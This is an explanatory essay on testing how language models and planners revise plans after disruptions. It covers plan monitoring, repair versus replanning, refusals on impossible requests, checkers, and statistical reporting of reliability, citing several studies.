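In one of their examples, an agent has to buy goods at one of two markets and take them to a depot. Suppose driving costs $10 for Market 1 and $30 for Market 2, and each unit costs $5 at Market 1 and $3 at Market 2. For 5 units, Market 1 is cheaper, at $35 against $45. If the order grows to 15 units, Market 2 is cheaper, at $75 against $85. The agent can still carry out the old plan, but doing so would waste $10.

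Fritz and McIlraith tested the monitor on 2,574 changes to nine shopping problems of this kind. Each change altered one number by up to 50% or switched one fact between true and false. The monitor confirmed that the plan was still optimal in 1,785 cases and found that it no longer worked in 105. It flagged the other 684 for replanning, although the old plan was still optimal in 340 of them.

So 344 changes left the plan workable but no longer the best, more than three times as many as broke it. A test that only replays the old plan through a validator would miss all 344. The proportions depend on how the researchers made the changes, and changes in a factory would produce different ones.

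The 340 unnecessary alarms occur because A*'s optimistic estimates can make an alternative look better than the current plan until the search works out the alternative's remaining steps. Fritz and McIlraith prove that whenever the monitor raises no alarm, the rest of the plan is optimal. Monitoring was on average 209 times as fast as planning again, although it was slower in 8 cases.

A tester who has time to solve each changed problem again doesn't need this speed, but the same three labels (infeasible, feasible but beaten, still optimal) are useful for testing a language model. Before asking for a new plan, the tester can ask the model which label applies to the old one. Counting missed changes and false alarms separately is important because, on the shopping problems, a model that always answered "still optimal" would be right 83% of the time but miss every plan that had become infeasible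 or been beaten.

Conditions may change again while the planner is working. *Generating Optimal Plans in Highly-Dynamic Domains* (Fritz and McIlraith, 2012) describes a hypothetical planner that takes 10 seconds to make a plan and 8 seconds to adjust it for what happened meanwhile. Fewer things happen in 8 seconds than in 10, so the next adjustment might take 6, and the planner eventually catches up. A planner that starts from scratch after every event may never finish. A new plan should therefore be feasible in the state in which it starts to run. If a model reasons for ten minutes about a failed machine, the tester should check its plan against the state of the workshop when the model finishes.

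### Why it can matter to keep the old plan

Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, argued that stability, meaning similarity between the old plan and the new one, is valuable in itself. They found that repair, which adapts the old plan, gave more stable plans than replanning from scratch and did so more efficiently. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, quotes their figures for one set of problems, in which repair changed 8.9% of the old plan's first-step actions and replanning changed 66.0%.

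Stability matters most when other people depend on the plan. They may have approved it, arranged their own work around it or told a customer when to come. Each change then requires another check or phone call. If nobody else has seen the plan, a low preservation rate may do no harm.

Fox and colleagues measured the distance between two plans by counting the actions that appear in only one of them. Plan Q is at distance 2 from plan P because it drops one way of running J3 and adds another. Running J3 before J1 gives a distance of 4. Unlike the preservation rate, this measure counts additions. If a new plan kept every step of the old one and added ten unnecessary machine cleanings, its preservation rate would be 100% but its distance would be 10.

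A preservation rate needs a reference value, as a cost does. With M2 out from hour 3, J3 has to move, so a feasible plan can keep at most two of the three assignments, and the highest possible preservation rate is 67%. On a larger problem, the tester can find this limit by running the solver twice. The first run finds the new optimum. The second run adds that optimum as a constraint and maximizes the number of old assignments kept.

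### Replanning, repair and editing on 700 trips

Yuan and colleagues' *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (September 2026) compares three ways of revising a trip that a traveller has already accepted. Every method receives the original request, the accepted trip, the list of disruptions and the updated availability data.

- **Replanning:** a language model reads the request once and extracts the requirements. A fixed program then uses the solver Z3 to find a trip that meets them. It makes no attempt to keep the old trip.
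- **Repair:** a program called IPyHOPPER, which uses no language model, treats the trip as a set of tasks divided into smaller tasks. It finds the action that fails and replaces the part of the plan around it. If that doesn't work, it tries again with a larger part. (*HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) tests IPyHOPPER against two other programs of this type.)
- **Editing:** a language model adds, replaces or deletes items in the old trip directly. It gets two rounds for one disruption and one more round for each further disruption.

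Of the 700 cases, 500 have a single disruption. In 375 of these, a flight, an optional hotel or an optional attraction becomes unavailable, but a feasible trip still exists. In the other 125, the traveller insists on a hotel that is no longer available, so the right answer is a refusal. The remaining 200 cases, all solvable, have two or three disruptions at once. A revised trip counts as a success only if it passes every check on requirements, budget, times and places.

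| Method and model | Repaired, of 375 | Refused, of 125 | Overall, one disruption | Overall, several disruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replanning, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 360 | 125 | 97.0% | 93.0% |
| Replanning, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 338 | 85 | 84.6% | 85.5% |
| Replanning, Qwen 3.8 Flash | 332 | 123 | 91.0% | 84.0% |
| Repair, no language model | 359 | 125 | 96.8% | 89.0% |
| Editing, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 314 | 125 | 87.8% | 67.0% |
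| Editing, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 318 | 125 | 88.6% | 75.5% |
| Editing, Qwen 3.8 Flash | 275 | 60 | 67.0% | 67.0% |

With one disruption, replanning with Gemini and the repair program differed by one case in 500, which is too small a difference to rank them. With several disruptions, replanning with Gemini solved 186 of 200 cases and the repair program solved 178. Replanning with either of the other two models did worse than the repair program, so the advantage was specific to Gemini.

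Editing's performance dropped most when several things went wrong together. With Gemini, editing repaired 46 of 50 trips that had lost a flight and a hotel, but only 19 of 50 that had also lost an attraction.

The methods differ much more in how they reach a feasible trip. The ranges in the next table cover the three language models, and the edit and preservation figures include only successful revisions.

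| | Replanning | Repair | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits, one disruption | 6.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Share of trip kept, one disruption | 65% | 93% | 92–93% |
| Edits, several disruptions | 9.0–9.1 | 2.2 | 2.1–2.2 |
| Share of trip kept, several disruptions | 57% | 87% | 86–87% |
| Tokens per trip, one disruption | 938–1,369 | 0 | 19,486–24,205 |
| Tokens per trip, several disruptions | 1,086–1,594 | 0 | 34,843–67,631 |
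| Median time, one disruption | 2.0–3.9 s | 2.0 s | 8.3–17.2 s |
| Median time, several disruptions | 2.6–4.5 s | 2.3 s | 12.3–30.8 s |

A traveller who loses one museum visit would therefore see one change with the repair program, but typically six or seven with replanning. Success rates alone would not reveal this difference, because the two methods succeed almost equally often.

Averages over successful revisions, like average optimality gaps, can mislead when the methods succeed on different trips. Yuan and colleagues checked for this by comparing the repair program with replanning by Gemini on the 346 single-disruption trips that both revised successfully. On these trips, replanning still made more edits (6.8 on average, versus 1.0 for repair) and kept less of the trip (65% versus 93%).

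It is less clear why replanning made more changes. The replanning program had no instruction to stay close to the old trip, so its many edits may be weak evidence of what a solver could do if given that objective. The study also does not measure an optimality gap, so the published scores can't show whether some of the extra changes made the trips cheaper or better.

The repair program's median time is also misleading. With several disruptions, the median was 2.3 seconds, but the program reached the 300-second limit in 12 of 200 cases, so its 95th percentile was 300 seconds. Those 12 cases account for 18 seconds of its 20.2-second average and for more than half of its 22 failures. A traveller at an airport desk would care more about these long waits than about the median, so a test should report the time limit, the number of timeouts and a high percentile.

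Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison does not isolate the effect of each approach. The methods also differed in their feedback, available options, and limits on time and attempts. The groups with several disruptions used different trips and were not matched for difficulty, so the third disruption may not have caused the fall from two disruptions to three. The team also reran 283 editing cases with DeepSeek and 43 with Gemini after technical errors. The raw records for editing with Qwen are missing, and all the disruptions were synthetic.

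### How refusals reversed a ranking

DeepSeek repaired 338 of the 375 solvable trips by replanning and 318 by editing. But it refused only 85 of the 125 impossible requests when replanning, compared with all 125 when editing. Editing therefore had the higher overall score, 88.6% against 84.6%.

The share of impossible cases in the test affects which method scores higher overall. In this test set, a quarter of the cases were impossible. If the share had been less than one seventh, and each method's success rate on each type of case had stayed the same, replanning would have scored higher. A single success rate therefore partly reflects the mix of cases the test's builders chose, so a report should give the repair rate and the refusal rate separately.

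A model can also refuse too often. One that refused everything would get full marks on the 125 impossible requests and score 25% overall. The tester should count refusals of solvable problems separately from infeasible plans, because a wrong refusal leaves the workshop idle, while an infeasible plan may send two jobs to one machine at the same time.

Failing to find a plan is different from determining that none exists. Yuan and colleagues count timeouts, crashes and malformed answers as failures even when the request was impossible, because these results don't show that the method recognised the conflict. A model that runs out of output space while working on an impossible schedule should therefore get no credit for refusing.

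The model also may not drop a requirement without saying so. In the workshop, for example, no feasible plan exists when M2 is out from hour 3 to hour 5 and the deadline is hour 5. Returning plan Q as the answer is wrong because it ends at hour 6. A response that says the deadline can't be met and offers plan Q as the earliest alternative is a correct refusal, and also the most useful answer for the workshop.

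The 125 impossible trips are a narrow test of this ability. In all of them, a required hotel is unavailable, so a simple rule that checks for this might catch every one. A broader test would include conflicts that appear only when the model adds up hours, costs or distances, as with the workshop's deadline.

### Why repair is not always easier

Nebel and Koehler (1995) proved in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation* that modifying an old plan is, in the worst case, as hard as planning from scratch.

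Trying to keep as many old steps as possible can make planning harder. Nebel and Koehler show that for some kinds of planning problems, a program can always decide quickly whether a plan exists, but deciding whether some plan keeps a given number of old steps is NP-complete, meaning no known method is fast in every case. This holds even when the old and new problems have the same starting state and differ in only one goal.

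The extra difficulty comes from choosing which steps to keep. A program can't generally pick the largest reusable part first and then fill in the rest, because a part is reusable only if the rest of the plan can be completed around it. In the workshop, keeping J1 and J2 in place works only because M1 has room for J3 afterwards. Nebel and Koehler therefore recommend keeping the maximum number of steps only when the steps themselves matter, not as a way to save time.

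These proofs concern worst cases, so they don't contradict the faster repairs that Fox and colleagues measured. In the travel study, IPyHOPPER usually finished in about two seconds, but some repairs never finished. A repair program can also save computation by returning a plan that keeps many old steps without proving that no other plan keeps more.

### Putting cost and changes into one objective

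The best new plan sometimes changes more than the people affected would like. If M3 becomes available, the workshop can keep plan P, which ends at hour 5, or move J3 to M3 and finish at hour 4. Suppose each hour until the last job ends costs $10, and each changed assignment costs w dollars in extra coordination. Moving J3 saves $10 and costs w dollars, so it is worthwhile only if w is less than 10.

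Any solver that minimises cost can handle such a penalty. *Planning with Minimal Disruption* (Pozanco, Morales and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for a related problem. It defines disruption as the number of facts that differ between the starting state and the final state, so its method does not need an old plan. In its example, a truck has to deliver two packages. Two plans have the same cost, but one leaves the truck at a customer's location and the other returns it to its starting point, which may be better for the next day's deliveries.

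One method adds a penalty for each changed fact to the cost of the plan and gives the result to an ordinary planner. The larger the penalty, the more plan cost the planner will accept to avoid a change. In one satellite task, the lowest-cost plan had a cost of 9 and changed 8 facts. With a very large penalty, the planner found a plan that had a cost of 12 and changed only 3. Some plans found with smaller penalties changed fewer facts than the original plan without a higher cost.

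Pozanco and colleagues tried two ways to count the changes. The exact method checks every fact after the plan reaches its goal. The other adds the penalty to each action as it happens, which is simpler but can count a change twice or count one that a later action reverses. In a small example, the simpler method counted 5 changes when there were 3.

The exact count took a lot of computation. Of 1,847 tasks, the planner solved 948 when it minimised cost alone, 893 with the approximate count and a penalty of 1 per change, and 123 with the exact count and the same penalty. In most of the tasks that both versions solved, the lowest-cost plan already changed as few facts as the new one. A separate objective is therefore most useful when a problem has many low-cost plans that differ in what they change.

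For replanning, the penalty should count changed assignments instead of changed facts. A tester who scores models this way must state the penalty in the prompt, because otherwise the model can't take it into account. If nobody knows the right value for the penalty, it is safer to report the optimality gap and the preservation rate separately, because a combined score would look more precise than it is.

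The penalty for changing an assignment can also depend on which assignment it is. The preservation rate in the travel study counts a flight and a day's attractions as one item each, but replacing a non-refundable flight may cost far more than switching to another museum.

### A threshold for repairing, replanning or giving up

Besides scoring the plan the model returned, a tester may want to judge whether the model was right to repair the old plan, make a new one or give up. In November 2026, Tewari published a mathematical model for this decision.

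The model first measures how many steps a failure affects. If one step fails, every later step that depends on it needs another check. In a ten-step plan where each step depends on the one before, a failure at step 1 affects all ten steps and a failure at step 10 affects only that one. If each step is equally likely to fail, a failure affects 5.5 steps on average. If the same ten steps form two separate chains of five, the average is 3.

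Tewari's general formula for this average is 1 + R/n, where n is the number of steps and R is the number of pairs in which one step depends on the other, directly or through steps in between. The single chain has 45 such pairs, which gives 1 + 45/10 = 5.5. The two chains have 10 pairs each, which gives 1 + 20/10 = 3. Ten independent steps have no such pairs, so a failure affects only one step.

The three choices then have these values:

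- Repair: the value of the best new plan, minus the loss in quality from patching, the cost of the repair, and a price for each changed step.
- Replan: the value of the best new plan, minus the cost of making it and the same price for each changed step.
- Give up: the value of the next best option, such as handing the task to a person.

Under Tewari's assumptions, the value of repair falls as the damage spreads, while the value of replanning stays the same. Repair is therefore the best choice up to some threshold of damage. Above that threshold, the agent should replan, or give up if even a new plan is worth less than giving up. If the penalty for changing the plan is high enough, repair beats replanning at every level of damage.

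In an invented example, a ten-step plan is worth $100. Making a new plan costs $22 and changes 8 steps. Repairing the old one costs $4 per affected step, including lost quality, and changes half of those steps. Step 4 of the single chain then fails, which affects 7 steps.

| Price per changed step | Value of repair | Value of replanning | Value of giving up | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $72 | $78 | $0 | replan |
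| $2 | $65 | $62 | $0 | repair |
| $2 | $65 | $62 | $70 | give up |

Repair and replanning break even at a charge of $1.33 per changed step. Without this charge, repair costs $6 more than replanning, but it changes 4.5 fewer steps, and 6 divided by 4.5 is 1.33. In a plan with two chains of five, a single failure affects at most 5 steps, so repair would cost at most $20, less than the $22 for a new plan, even if changes were free.

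This penalty becomes more important as language models make replanning easier. If replanning takes no effort and nobody minds changes, the model's best choice is to replan after every event. When replanning is that easy, the only reason to keep a working but imperfect plan is that others rely on it. Tewari concludes that systems that make plans easily should include an explicit penalty for changing them.

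Tewari also considers repeated disruptions. Each repair may make the plan slightly harder to run and to repair again, so after enough repairs it is better to start over. It can also be right to continue with a plan that nobody would choose if they were starting fresh, because revising it has drawbacks too. Measuring the damage is worthwhile only if the result could change the decision. If a system's failures are always severe, it may as well replan at once.

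A tester could calculate from these values how much less a model's choice is worth than the best one. In the first row of the table, a model that chose repair would lose $6. The size of the loss is more informative than marking the choice wrong, because near the threshold the options are worth almost the same and either is acceptable.

Tewari proved these results from the assumptions of a theoretical model and checked them by computer on randomly generated cases, but ran no experiments with working agents. The paper compares its predictions with the travel study, where replanning beat the repair program only when there were several disruptions and the planner used the strongest language model. That fits the idea that deeper damage favours replanning, but Tewari placed the study's results on the theoretical model's chart by judgement, without fitting the model to the data.

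Some inputs are also hard to obtain. A system can log the resources used to repair a plan or make a new one, but someone has to choose how heavily to penalize a changed step. The count of affected steps is an upper limit on how many need to change. If another flight arrives at the same time as the cancelled one, the rest of the trip can stay as it is, even though every later step depended on the flight. Tewari works at an investment firm that focuses on AI and discloses possibly holding investments whose value the paper's themes could affect.

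## Turning test results into a statement about reliability

A manager who wants to send a model's plans straight to the workshop's machines needs to know how often a plan will fail there. A feasibility rate of 90% isn't enough to determine this, because for the other 10% of problems the system may have produced no plan, or a plan that runs two jobs on one machine at the same time.

### Four outcomes instead of one score

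Suppose a checker, such as a validator, releases only the plans it accepts. Each test problem then has one of four outcomes:

- **Correct plan:** the system releases a plan that works.
- **Correct refusal:** the system reports that no feasible plan exists, and this is true.
- **Caught failure:** the system releases nothing, because the checker rejected the plan or the model never finished one.
- **Wrong plan let through:** the system releases a plan that doesn't work.

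A wrong refusal doesn't fit neatly. If the system passes every unproven refusal to a person, a wrong one becomes a caught failure.

In an invented example, the workshop faces 100 changes, 80 of which have a feasible plan. The same model runs without a checker, with a checker that lacks one rule, and with a sound checker, meaning one that rejects every wrong plan.

| Outcome | No checker | Checker lacks a rule | Sound checker |
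|---|---|---|---|
| Correct plan | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| Correct refusal | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Caught failure | 2 | 14 | 20 |
| Wrong plan let through | 18 | 6 | 0 |

With the sound checker, the workshop gets no plan in the 18 cases where it would have got a wrong one. This makes the system safer but no more capable, because the workshop still has only 68 plans for 80 solvable changes.

With the incomplete checker, wrong plans make up 6% of all problems but 8% of the 74 released plans. Anyone who acts on a released plan needs the 8% figure, which is 100% minus the fidelity. All six wrong plans will run if released plans go straight to the machines, but a supervisor who reads each plan first may stop some of them.

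*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) counts both invalid plans and wrong refusals as failures, so its measure can't show how many invalid plans would reach the machines. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) keeps safety violations out of its overall reliability score because an average can hide the catastrophic harm done by a system that behaves well 99% of the time.

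The GPT-4o-era models tested by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues correctly refused in only 32 of 360 attempts at unsolvable tasks, and wrongly refused in 1 of 1,440 attempts at solvable ones. A sound checker would block any plan produced in the other 328 attempts at unsolvable tasks, but it wouldn't increase the number of correct refusals. It could also block the illegal actions that ended most step-by-step attempts, but whether the models would then recover is unknown.

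Checkers that rely on a language model can miss many errors. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, describes a commercial system in which a small model inspects recalculated spreadsheets. The model flagged only about 20% of the wrong ones, and the system repaired about three quarters of those flagged. The company was testing its own product, but the result is easier to believe because it is unfavorable.

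### How much a score can vary by chance

In the travel study, replanning with Gemini handled 485 of 500 single-disruption cases correctly and the repair program handled 484. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true success rate, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. For s successes in n problems, with p = s/n and z = 1.96, the ends of the Wilson interval are:

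(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 485 in 500, this gives 95.1% to 98.2%. For 484, it gives 94.9% to 98.0%, which is almost the same range.

Because both methods attempted the same trips, a tester can also compare them on only the 27 trips where their results differed. Only replanning succeeded on 14 of these, and only the repair program succeeded on the other 13. The split would have to be about 20 to 7 before chance became an unlikely explanation.

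Small test sets give very wide intervals. ConstraintBench, by Tso and colleagues, has 20 problems in each domain, and 13 successes in 20 give an interval of 43% to 82%. Most differences between models within a single domain are therefore too small to interpret.

Detecting rare failures requires even larger tests. If none of 100 released plans is wrong, the true share of wrong plans could be as high as 3.7%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the tester would need about 3,800 released plans with none wrong. Where a wrong plan could damage a machine, proving the validator correct is probably more practical than relying on sampling.

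### What repeated runs can and cannot add

Adding problems can reduce the variance of an average score further than rerunning the same problems can. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives this variance, for M problems with N runs of each, as (τ² + w/N)/M, where τ² is the variance of the true success rate between problems and w is the average variance of a single run on a given problem. More runs per problem shrink only w/N, while more problems shrink the contributions of both τ² and w/N.

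In a simulation of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, treating the 400 results as independent tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, while the correct calculation gave 7.3. The 95% interval is therefore roughly ±14 points instead of ±5. Extra runs make a claim about only those 20 tasks precise, but to make a claim about all the changes a workshop might face, the tester needs more tasks, and they have to resemble the real ones.

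Repeated runs are still necessary because the score from one run can be misleading. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at software-repair tasks, running each configuration ten times on the same 500 tasks. Within a configuration, single-run scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature, which controls random variation in a model's output, to zero did not remove the differences. One task can also account for much of a configuration's lead. In one comparison in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a configuration led by 0.054 on a group of tasks, partly because it led by 0.300 on one of them.

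Repeated runs also show whether a stronger model solves new problems or solves the same ones more consistently. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compares two models, Luna and Sol, on diagnosing the causes of faults, with three runs per case. Sol, the stronger model, was mostly better because it was more consistent. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher with Sol, but the share solved in some runs and not in others fell from 32–36% with Luna to 7–8% with Sol.

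A model can also succeed consistently with plans that differ from run to run. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026), repeated runs usually called the same tools in the same order (average similarity 0.87) but varied more in the details they passed to those tools (0.69). This variation did not measurably affect success. In a schedule, however, such details include the machine and the starting hour. The workshop has eight optimal schedules, so a model could return a different one each time, score 100%, and still confuse anyone who had begun to follow the first.

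### Success at least once and success every time

Two measures summarise repeated attempts at a problem. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) credits pass@k to work on code generation by Chen and colleagues (2021) and pass^k to the agent benchmark τ-bench by Yao and colleagues (2024). If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k.

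A tester doesn't know p, the model's true success rate on a problem, and has to estimate pass^k, the probability that k runs all succeed, from a limited number of runs. Suppose a model succeeds in four of five runs on one problem. Three runs can be chosen from those five in ten ways, and four of those choices contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 40%. Cubing the observed 80% would give 51%, and Milletarì and Kundu show that this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average. The tester should calculate the estimate for each problem and then average the results.

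The 107 tasks in *ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) require an agent to read business data, write optimization code and submit a decision, such as a production plan. A submission passes if it is feasible and reaches a quality threshold. The researchers ran DeepSeek V4 Pro three times on every task.

| Difficulty | Tasks | Average pass rate | Passed at least once | Passed all three times |
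|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 32 | 39.6% | 18 (56.3%) | 7 (21.9%) |
| Medium | 41 | 28.5% | 18 (43.9%) | 6 (14.6%) |
| Hard | 34 | 13.7% | 11 (32.4%) | 1 (2.9%) |
| All | 107 | 27.1% | 47 (43.9%) | 14 (13.1%) |

The same three runs can therefore be reported as 44% or 13%. The higher figure matters if a checker can pick out a successful attempt, and the lower one if the workshop needs the model to succeed every time. Some planning studies already report the stricter count. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025), for example, gives the number of PDDL tasks solved in all three runs.

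A consistency score needs the success rate beside it, because a model that fails every time is perfectly consistent. On one group of analytical tasks in *DMAIC-Bench*, 11 of 13 agents got no task fully right in all three attempts, because the same failures kept recurring.

### Ten changes in a row

A plan in use may go through many changes. If a model handles each one correctly with probability 96%, and failures are independent, it handles ten in a row correctly with probability 0.96^10, or 66%. To reach 95% for ten changes, it would need to handle each one correctly with probability 99.5%.

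Uncertainty grows along the sequence too. The interval of 95.1% to 98.2% for a single change becomes roughly 61% to 83% for ten.

Failures are rarely independent, so the true figure can be above or below 66%. Suppose the model always succeeds in half of all workshops, where the problems are simple, and succeeds 92% of the time in the other half. The average is still 96%, but 72% of workshops get through ten changes without a failure, because the failures are concentrated in one group. The three *ORAgentBench* runs show the same effect. If every task had the average pass rate of 27.1%, only 2% would pass all three runs, but 13% did.

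Success can also depend on earlier changes, because each repair may leave a schedule that is harder to repair next time, as Tewari's model allows. If the success rate starts at 96% and falls by one percentage point with each change, the chance of handling all ten changes is 41%. A test that starts every change from a fresh plan would not detect this decline.

It is therefore better to test whole sequences and count those without a failure. In some *ORAgentBench* tasks, for example, Li and colleagues reveal new events in stages, keep earlier commitments in force, and fail the whole task if one revised plan is infeasible.

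### Retries and when to stop repairing

With a sound checker, a system can try several times and release the first plan that passes, which raises its success rate from pass@1 to pass@k. How much this helps depends on the model. *Means-Ends Analysis Helps LLMs Plan in Continuous-State Domains* (Li and Kingsford, 2026) used a validator to check plans for mixing liquids. On the 53 problems that required intermediate mixtures, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with plain step-by-step prompting succeeded in 33.3% of single attempts and solved 64.2% of the problems at least once in three attempts. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 16.4% and 18.9%, so retrying would have helped little.

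If the checker is not sound, each retry gives a wrong plan another chance to pass. Suppose the checker misses 5% of wrong plans at random. When a problem has no solution, every plan is wrong, and the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes is about 40%. Retrying until a plan passes is therefore riskiest on problems with no solution, where the system should refuse.

Repair can also break a correct plan. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) derives a rule for when to stop repairing. Let b be the probability that the current plan is correct, α the chance that a repair fixes a wrong plan, and β the chance that it breaks a correct one. Another repair changes the probability of being correct by (1 − b)α − bβ, so it helps only while b is below α/(α + β). If α is 0.4 and β is 0.1, the system should stop once the plan is more than 80% likely to be correct.

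They estimated b from eight votes by a language model and tested the stopping rule on mathematics, code and tool use, but not on schedules. In a deliberately difficult set-up with a small model, 70.0% of the initial answers to mathematics problems were correct, but only 11.6% were correct after five compulsory rounds of repair. With the rule, 72.2% were correct. This is too close to 70.0% to show that repair helped, but the rule did prevent the damage caused by compulsory repair. In an easier set-up, five rounds raised the share from 74.0% to 87.5%, while the rule stopped slightly too early and reached 84.5%.

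The rule works only if the votes distinguish right answers from wrong ones. With a verifier that could barely tell them apart, the rule cut the share of correct answers from 80.3% to 22.3%. A more cautious version, which replaced an answer only if the new one got at least five more of the eight votes, kept the share at 79.3%.

An exact validator makes the decision much simpler. Once it accepts a plan, b is 1 and the system should stop repairing for feasibility. If it rejects the plan, another repair can't make feasibility worse, so the system should try one if the chance of a fix is high enough to justify the extra work. To lower a feasible plan's cost, the system should keep the best plan found so far and replace it only with a lower-cost plan that the validator accepts.

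### Changing versions and the cost of an accepted plan

A provider can change a model without changing its name. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues used a dated version of GPT-4o but reached Gemini 2.0 Flash under an undated name, and they warn that the behaviour of such services may change. A report should therefore give the test date as well as the model version. Users should also rerun a fixed set of problems from time to time. Twenty problems are too few, since 13 successes are compatible with a true success rate of either 50% or 80%.

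Cost per attempt is misleading when many attempts fail. In the same study, an attempt at writing a complete plan cost $0.007 on average, and an attempt at acting step by step cost $0.031, about four times as much. Dividing the total cost by the number of correct plans gives about $0.02 and $0.18, a factor of eight. Spending more also doesn't reliably produce better plans. The best system on *ORAgentBench* was neither the slowest nor the most expensive.

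Staff time may cost more than all of this. If someone spends $5 worth of time on each of the 20 caught failures in the first example, that adds $1.47 to the cost of each of the 68 correct plans.

### What to publish

A usable claim might read: "On 500 solvable changes sampled from last year's records, this version, with up to three attempts, released 485 correct plans (95% interval 95.1 to 98.2%) and no wrong ones (at most 0.8% of released plans)." It specifies the problems, the version and the attempt limit, and it separates missing plans from wrong ones. Any such evaluation should publish the figures in the table, along with the number of problems, the number of runs and an interval for each rate.

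| Figure | Denominator |
|---|---|
| Feasibility rate | all test problems |
| Joint optimality rate, with its tolerance | all test problems |
| Median and mean optimality gap | feasible plans; for comparisons, problems that both systems solved |
| Correct refusals | problems proven to have no feasible plan |
| Wrong refusals | problems with a feasible plan |
| Caught failures | all test problems |
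| Wrong plans let through | all test problems, and separately all released plans |
| Preservation rate | assignments in the old plan, for feasible new plans only |
| Success at least once and every time in k runs | problems run k times |
| Sequences of changes handled without a failure | all sequences tested |
| Total cost, including failed attempts and staff time | correct plans released |
| Median and 95th-percentile response time | all test problems, including timeouts |
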